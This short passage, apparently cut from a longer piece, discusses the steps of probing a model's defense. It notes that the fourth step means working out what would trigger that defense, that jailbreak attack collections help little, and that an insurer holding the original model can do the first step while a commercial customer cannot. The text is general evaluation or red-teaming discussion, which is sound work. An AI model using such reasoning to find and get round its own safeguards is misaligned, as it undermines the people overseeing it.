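Most of these steps are routine programming. The fourth takes more thought because somebody has to work out what would trigger this particular defense. Attack collections written for jailbreaks offer little help with that. The insurer can do the first step because it has the original model, but a customer of a commercial model usually cannot.
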